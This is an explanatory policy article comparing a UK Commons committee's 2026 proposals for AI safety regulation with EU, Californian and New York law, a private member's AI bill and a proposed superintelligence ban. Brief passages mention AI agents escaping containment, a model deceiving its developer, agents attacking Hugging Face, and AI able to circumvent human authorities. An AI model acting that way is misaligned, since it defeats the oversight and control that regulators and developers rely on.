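The committee opened its inquiry on 13 October by hearing former OpenAI and Anthropic employees explain the safety concerns that led them to leave. It then put their evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). Four weeks later it sent its report to be printed. The report is the first of a planned series and deals mainly with what the UK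 could do at home in the next few years.

### Ten weaknesses in UK safeguards

The committee found ten weaknesses:

1. Nobody has defined which harms are unacceptable or how much risk is too much.
2. No authority has a statutory power to get access to models.
3. Developers do not need anyone independent to verify their safety claims.
4. Controls on training, testing, internal deployment and containment are insufficient.
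5. Developers do not have to produce evidence that a high-risk system is safe before they release it.
6. Nobody has to report AI incidents or near misses.
7. No authority can restrict or halt an unsafe deployment.
8. Safeguards are too weak for releases that nobody can reverse, such as publishing a model's weights.
9. Liability is unclear, and people who suffer harm lack good routes to redress.
10. Whistleblowers have too little protection.

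Some of these descriptions are too broad, since the ICO and the CMA can already demand information and stop some conduct within their own remits. But the list accurately describes what no authority can do about the safety of a model in general.

The first weakness affects most of the others. Developers told the MPs they would not release an unsafe model, but they apply different safety thresholds and decide for themselves whether their models meet them, according to SCL, the website of the Society for Computers & Law. If two companies found that their models were equally good at planning a cyberattack, one could release its model and the other could withhold it without either breaking its promise. A regulator that blocked the release would have to defend its decision in court, which would be difficult if nobody had set a limit for the model to exceed.

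The committee wants ministers to set these limits, because ministers answer to Parliament. It suggests five kinds of action, each of which it considers too limited on its own: legislation aimed at known risks, a general duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal offences for misusing models, and an international convention.

Ministers have already made some use of the first and fourth, for example in the offence covering generators of child sexual abuse images. The duty to prevent harm would be a much bigger change. It could cover dangers nobody foresaw when Parliament passed the law, but developers would be less sure what it required until a regulator published guidance or a court decided a case.

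### A regulator separate from AISI

Under the committee's proposal, ministers would decide what risks society should accept, AISI would supply the technical evidence, and a new statutory regulator would enforce the rules. For example, ministers might decide that no company should sell a model that could take over a well-defended hospital network without human help. AISI could test whether a model can do this, and the regulator could then order the developer to add safeguards or keep the model off the market.

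An article that LabourList published in December 2025 proposed making AISI the regulator, rather than having two bodies, because it already has the expertise. A separate regulator would have to compete for the same few specialists, at salaries most regulators can't pay. The committee's design partly meets the Tony Blair Institute's objection that AISI would lose companies' trust if it became a regulator.

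*From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a chapter from the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposes a "flexible, principles-based regulator" for the most advanced AI development. In principles-based regulation, such as the FCA's Consumer Duty, the law sets the results companies must achieve, and the regulator issues guidance on how to achieve them.

A principle that developers must contain dangerous models during testing would still make sense after the technology changed. If a rule instead listed the approved ways to isolate a computer, a company might comply and still let its agents escape by a route the list did not cover. But principles give the regulator more discretion, and a company may learn only afterwards that it misjudged what they required.

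Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, introduced the Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill in November 2023 to create an AI regulator. It was a private member's bill, meaning that an individual MP or peer proposed it rather than the government. The Lords passed it, but the 2024 election stopped it from going further, and he reintroduced it in March 2025. According to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*, the UK opted for sectoral regulation instead of creating an AI regulator.

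His AI Authority would have looked for gaps between existing regulators and coordinated their work. Businesses would have had to appoint an AI officer and let accredited auditors examine their systems. Anyone training a model would have had to give the Authority a record of the third-party data they used. The Bill included no power to block a release, so it would have dealt with the second and third weaknesses the committee listed better than the seventh.

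### Laws already made abroad

Some frontier developers already have legal duties abroad similar to what the committee wants. The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026, though developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply. ITPro noted in August 2026 that the EU rules include proactive testing of models.

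California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which has applied since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage the most serious risks and to keep to what they publish. New York's RAISE Act, which lawmakers amended to resemble SB 53 more closely, takes effect in January 2027.

California may soon go further. On the day the Commons committee published its report, Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations from four experts he had asked to review the state's AI safety laws. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), he had also told officials to speed up work on two new laws, one creating a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems and the other a register of AI auditors. The experts' recommendations have no legal force unless the state acts on them, and legislators could not introduce new bills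 until 7 December.

### Which developers a law would cover

Lawmakers need a test that developers can apply before they know how capable a model will be. The EU and California both count the calculations used in training. The EU presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", and applies stricter rules to it, if its training took more than 10²⁵ (ten trillion trillion) calculations. A developer can argue that its model is less dangerous than the count suggests, and the European Commission can also apply the stricter rules to a model below the threshold that seems just as capable.

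California's threshold is ten times higher, at 10²⁶. The state's most demanding duties apply only to developers that pass this threshold and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting affiliated companies. New York's amended law is similar. The revenue test exempts start-ups and university laboratories from these duties, but it could also exempt a small company with a very capable model.

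The number of calculations is easy to check but only roughly related to danger. A protein-design model may need far less computing power than a chatbot and still be more useful to someone making a biological weapon. Ritchie and colleagues propose separate defensive measures against the risks from biological design tools.

The Commons committee would apply its duties to "designated" high-risk systems. Developers would have to reassess a system after any material change in its capabilities, safeguards or use, according to SCL. For example, a developer might let a chatbot run programs on users' computers without retraining the underlying model. The number of training calculations would stay the same, but the chatbot could do much more damage, so the rule would probably require a new assessment.

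Lord Holmes's requirement for an AI officer would have applied to businesses that develop, deploy or use AI, so it would have covered Count Your Pennies, the accountancy firm with the recruitment tool, as well as the company that trained the model. OpenAI instead wants mandatory safety rules that concentrate on the biggest AI companies, according to TechRadar's *Nowhere in the world, including the UK*. The article points out that a company with billions of dollars can more easily afford expensive independent testing, so OpenAI might gain an advantage over slightly smaller rivals. It would still make little sense to impose the same tests on an accountancy firm, which can't change the model.

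### What developers would have to do

The EU requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documents for the authorities, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. They must also give companies that build on their models enough information to understand what the models can and cannot do. Developers of free, open-source models are exempt from some of these duties unless their models pose systemic risk.

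The EU duty would help a company like the hospital supplier in the earlier example, which had no general right under UK device law to see the developer's test results. Even under the EU rules, it might not receive them in full.

The developer of a model with systemic risk must also test it, including by trying to make it misbehave, and reduce the risks found. The developer must report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Developers can show that they comply by following a code of practice. Most of the leading American developers signed the code, but Meta refused and must show compliance in other ways.

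California lets developers choose their own tests and decide which risks are acceptable. A large developer must publish a safety framework, and the state can seek a penalty if the company does not follow it. This makes promises like those sixteen companies made at Seoul legally enforceable, but no stricter. The company must also send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks it finds in its internal use of models, a stage the UK hardly regulates.

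The Commons committee wants more evidence than California requires. Developers of designated systems would have to support their safety claims with evidence and have their assessments independently scrutinised before deployment. The four Californian experts similarly want the state to set baseline standards, with independent testing throughout training, development and deployment.

California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York will allow 72 hours. Under SB 53, losing control of a model generally counts as a critical safety incident only if somebody is hurt, or if the model deceived its developer in a way that shows a greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI may therefore have had no duty under the California law to report its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July 2026.

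The Californian experts recommend that developers report more kinds of incident, and critical ones within 48 hours. The Commons committee would include near misses. UK ministers were also considering near-miss reports, but Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute warned that the duty might fall only on operators of essential services that suffer an attack, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. A water company could report that an agent had entered its network, but it might not know which model the agent ran on or whether the developer had seen the behaviour before.

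### Who would get access to a model

The Commission can demand a developer's documents and question its staff. If the documents aren't enough to establish whether the developer has complied, the Commission can evaluate the model through online access or its source code, and can appoint independent experts to help. This is close to the statutory power that the Commons committee found Britain lacked. Under SB 53, California mainly receives developers' own accounts of their risks and incidents.

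A right of access is less useful if the developer chooses who uses it. Rif Saurous, of the non-profit evaluator METR, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies they assess. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that four experts suggested licensing auditors, revoking the licences of those that lost their independence, and perhaps having state officials assign auditors to companies. A financial auditor that depends on one large client has the same problem. Few organisations can test a frontier model, so a developer and its evaluator are likely to work together again.

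Publication is a separate difficulty. Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons committee, told the prime minister, Andy Burnham, on 30 November that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. Burnham told him that independent experts might work inside the companies, but did not say whether a developer could refuse them (Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). A developer can have good reasons to redact such evidence, for example if it would help an attacker. A law could let the regulator see everything and decide what to publish, so that the decision wasn't the developer's alone.

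### Who could stop a release

The committee's proposed regulator could pause high-risk training and testing, delay or prohibit deployment, and suspend a service if nobody could control its risks. No other design discussed here gives one authority powers over so many stages.

The EU does not require developers to get permission before release. But if the Commission finds a serious problem, it can require the developer to restrict the model in the EU, withdraw it or recall it, and can fine a developer that refuses. The Commission could do little about weights that thousands of people had already downloaded, so the committee's power to delay a release would matter most for open-weight models (those whose weights the developer publishes).

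SB 53 does not let California block a release. The experts want the state to be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, and they want developers to show in advance that they can carry one out. They also propose letting the state limit the use of AI to build more capable AI, and requiring developers to disclose how much computing power they devote to this work. In Britain, the government has rejected a "kill switch", according to Mondaq.

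A power to pause training, like a duty to contain models, would be easier to enforce in London than abroad. If OpenAI were training a model in Texas, a British regulator might not know the training had begun.

| Law or proposal | Who must comply | Access | Power to stop | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commons committee's proposal | Developers of designated high-risk systems | Independent evaluators, with a statutory right | Regulator could pause training, block release or suspend a service | Restriction or suspension, alongside new liability rules |
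| Lord Holmes's bill | Businesses that develop, deploy or use AI | Accredited auditors | None over a release | Fines and offences that ministers could create |
| EU AI Act | General-purpose developers, with stricter rules above 10²⁵ calculations | Commission can demand documents and evaluate the model | Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model in the EU | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
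| California's SB 53 | Mainly developers above 10²⁶ calculations and $500 million revenue | State receives risk summaries and incident reports | None over a release | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Mainly large developers, as in California | State office receives filings and incident reports | None over a release | Up to $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation |

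### A ban on superintelligence

Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill in September 2026. By then he chaired the Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose report called for a single AI regulator. The pressure group ControlAI drafted the bill, which would ban the development, deployment and operation of superintelligence, usually defined as AI that far exceeds human abilities. More than 70 MPs and peers have backed a ban.

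According to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), the bill would ban superintelligence, which it defines as an AI system that could seriously damage UK security because it is able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the relevant human authorities.

This definition avoids a dispute about what intelligence is, but it would be hard to apply in advance, because nobody can safely test whether a system could escape the government's control by letting it try. On a broad reading, it might also cover a much more limited hacking agent that could get round the police and shut down the electricity grid. Courts would have to decide how much capability was enough.

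In practice, the bill would rely mostly on the government monitoring and restricting "precursors", the resources and other inputs that could contribute to superintelligence. These might include large numbers of specialised chips, which are easier to find than a dangerous capability, but companies use the same chips to train ordinary models and run scientific simulations. The government would have to decide when a training run came too close to superintelligence, so it would need many of the same tests and experts as the Commons committee's regulator.

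The bill's second reading, when MPs debate whether they support a bill in principle, was due on Friday 13 November. The outcome does not seem to have been reported. MPs may have debated the bill or run out of time before reaching it, as often happens on the Fridays set aside for private members' bills. Mondaq had thought the bill unlikely to progress much further because it lacked government backing.

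In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Congressman Greg Casar have proposed a similar ban, along with a broader pause on AI development until the country has safety rules. A British ban alone would not stop an American or Chinese company from building superintelligence in its own country, so Sobel's bill calls for the UK to seek an international prohibition.

### The price of one omission

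Suppose a Californian developer has a worldwide turnover of €20 billion. It trains a model using more than 10²⁵ calculations, then sells it in France and Britain without testing whether the model can help people attack computer networks. The developer discloses that it didn't test for this, and it processes no personal data unlawfully.

In the EU, the developer has probably broken its duty to evaluate a model with systemic risk. The maximum fine is the higher of €15 million and 3% of turnover:

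3% × €20 billion = €600 million

The Commission would therefore apply the €600 million limit, since the €15 million limit applies only to companies with turnover below €500 million. It would have to show that the developer acted intentionally or negligently, hear the developer's side, and set a fine that suited the seriousness and length of the breach. The fine could be far below the maximum, and the developer could challenge it in the EU's courts. The Commission could also require the developer to carry out the missing work or take the model off the EU market.

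In Britain, the developer would face no fine for the same omission, because no general duty requires the test. If it falsely told British consumers that it had carried out the test, and the claim was likely to affect their decision to buy, the CMA could fine it up to 10% of turnover, or €2 billion. That fine would be for misleading consumers, so the developer could avoid it by saying nothing about the test.

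California could seek up to $1 million for the violation if the model also passed the state's higher computing-power threshold and the developer had promised the test in its own safety framework. That is about 0.005% of turnover, assuming a dollar and a euro are worth roughly the same. A company this size could easily pay it, though it might care more about the publicity or a court ruling that it had broken its own safety rules.

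The Commission has had these powers only since August, and investigating a frontier developer takes time and expertise, so the large maximum fine does not prove that the law works. But an EU official who discovers that the test is missing can cite a legal duty and a penalty, while a British official can only ask the company to do the test.

### Whether foreign rules protect people in Britain

If a developer tests and fixes a model to satisfy the EU, its British customers may benefit too, because developers often sell the same model in many countries and keeping a less safe version just for Britain would cost extra. A British law that required the same tests again might add paperwork without making anyone safer, which is a good argument against creating a separate British test for every risk the EU already covers.

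The protection is incomplete, however. The Commission can order a model off the EU market, but the developer could keep selling it in Britain. The developer might also fix a problem only on its European service, for example by adding a filter that it doesn't run for British users. Serious incidents are reported to EU or Californian authorities, which have no general duty to pass the reports to a British regulator.

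Foreign laws also don't cover every model that could harm someone in Britain. The EU rules may not apply to a model that a company doesn't offer in Europe, such as Mythos 5.1 at its launch, and the EU Act generally excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market. California's law covers some internal use, but the state has no responsibility for protecting British hospitals, and its legislators could weaken the law without consulting the UK.

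A British law could draw on foreign rules without copying all of them. Parliament could require developers to give a UK regulator the safety documents and incident reports they already prepare for the EU, adding information only about risks particular to Britain. This would be little extra work for developers, and the regulator would learn about problems sooner. Parliament would have to give the regulator the power to act on those problems separately.

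### Whether Britain can bind American companies

The Commons committee describes most developers of the most advanced models as American or Chinese companies "outwith the UK's jurisdictional reach". Ritchie and colleagues point out that the UK lacks the United States' direct influence over the AI industry, the EU's power to shape markets and China's economic weight.

The committee's phrase is too strong as a description of the law. Britain already applies data protection and consumer law to foreign companies that serve people in the UK, and the EU applies its AI rules to foreign developers that enter its market. It is harder to know whether a company would choose to comply with a British law or leave the UK market.

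That depends on what the law demands. If the developer in the earlier example earned 5% of its turnover in Britain, or €1 billion a year, it would be unlikely to give that up to avoid sending documents it had already written for the EU. It might delay a launch if a British regulator needed two months to examine every update, and it might keep a model out of Britain if the regulator demanded changes that would make the model less useful everywhere else.

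The Centre for the Governance of AI found that companies already hold some models back from Britain, though less often than from the EU. If British businesses got new models two months late, some would lose work to competitors abroad. Hospitals might also wait longer for a model that was better at finding flaws in their software. A regulator could reduce the delay by accepting foreign tests where they were good enough and examining closely only the models that posed new dangers.

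Britain has least influence over developers with no business in the country. Chinese companies are publishing more open-weight models, which anyone can download, and the committee notes that these are cheap, easy to adopt and difficult to control after release. A British ban on such a model could stop a bank from using it openly but would not stop a criminal who already had a copy. An international agreement would do more than a domestic law in these cases. According to SCL, the committee wants ministers to publish their objectives for the UK's G20 presidency within three months, but it does not want talks abroad to delay safeguards at home.

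### Whether compulsion would cost Britain its access

In August 2026 Narayan told Reuters that Britain's access to frontier models before release was "really, really unique", and that only the United States had the same access. He said he would consider a law to force testing if it became necessary, but he didn't want to obsess over the mechanism. If a law made developers more guarded, Britain might lose its early, informal access and be left with a legal right that was still in dispute when the model went on sale.

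Some evidence supports this. In April AISI tested Mythos Preview, and no other government body outside the United States had access for safety testing, even though the EU had an AI Act and Britain did not. But the Commission could not yet enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models, and Anthropic had not released the model to the public. The episode shows that good relations can win unusual access, but not that a law would have prevented it.

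Since then, the American request for delay and the untested launch of Mythos 5.1 have made voluntary access look less secure. Both happened even though AISI had not threatened Anthropic with fines or gained any new powers over it, so keeping access voluntary had not protected AISI from decisions made in Washington or by Anthropic.

Developers have also become more willing to accept rules. OpenAI has called for mandatory independent assessment and rules on when development should slow or stop. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* (2026) reports that the principles for legislation in Dario Amodei's November essay also included ways to manage the pace of development. Burnham told Byrne that some people in the AI companies were worried by how fast development was accelerating and thought intervention was needed. A company that asks for regulation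 in general may still fight a particular British law, but it would find it harder to claim that any legal duty must end its cooperation.

The US government is a bigger obstacle. American officials have already put their own access first, and a British duty to share a model could conflict with an American order not to share it. They may still value British help with testing, because the US AI testing body has roughly an eighth of AISI's budget, according to AP.

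Parliament could allow for that by requiring every large developer to tell AISI about a new model before launch and offer access, unless a foreign government had forbidden it. The developer would then have to say that it was under such an order, unless the order itself was secret. AISI still couldn't test the model, but the National Cyber Security Centre could warn hospitals and power companies to prepare for it. The law could also let AISI agree wider access with willing companies, and compel only those that refused the minimum.
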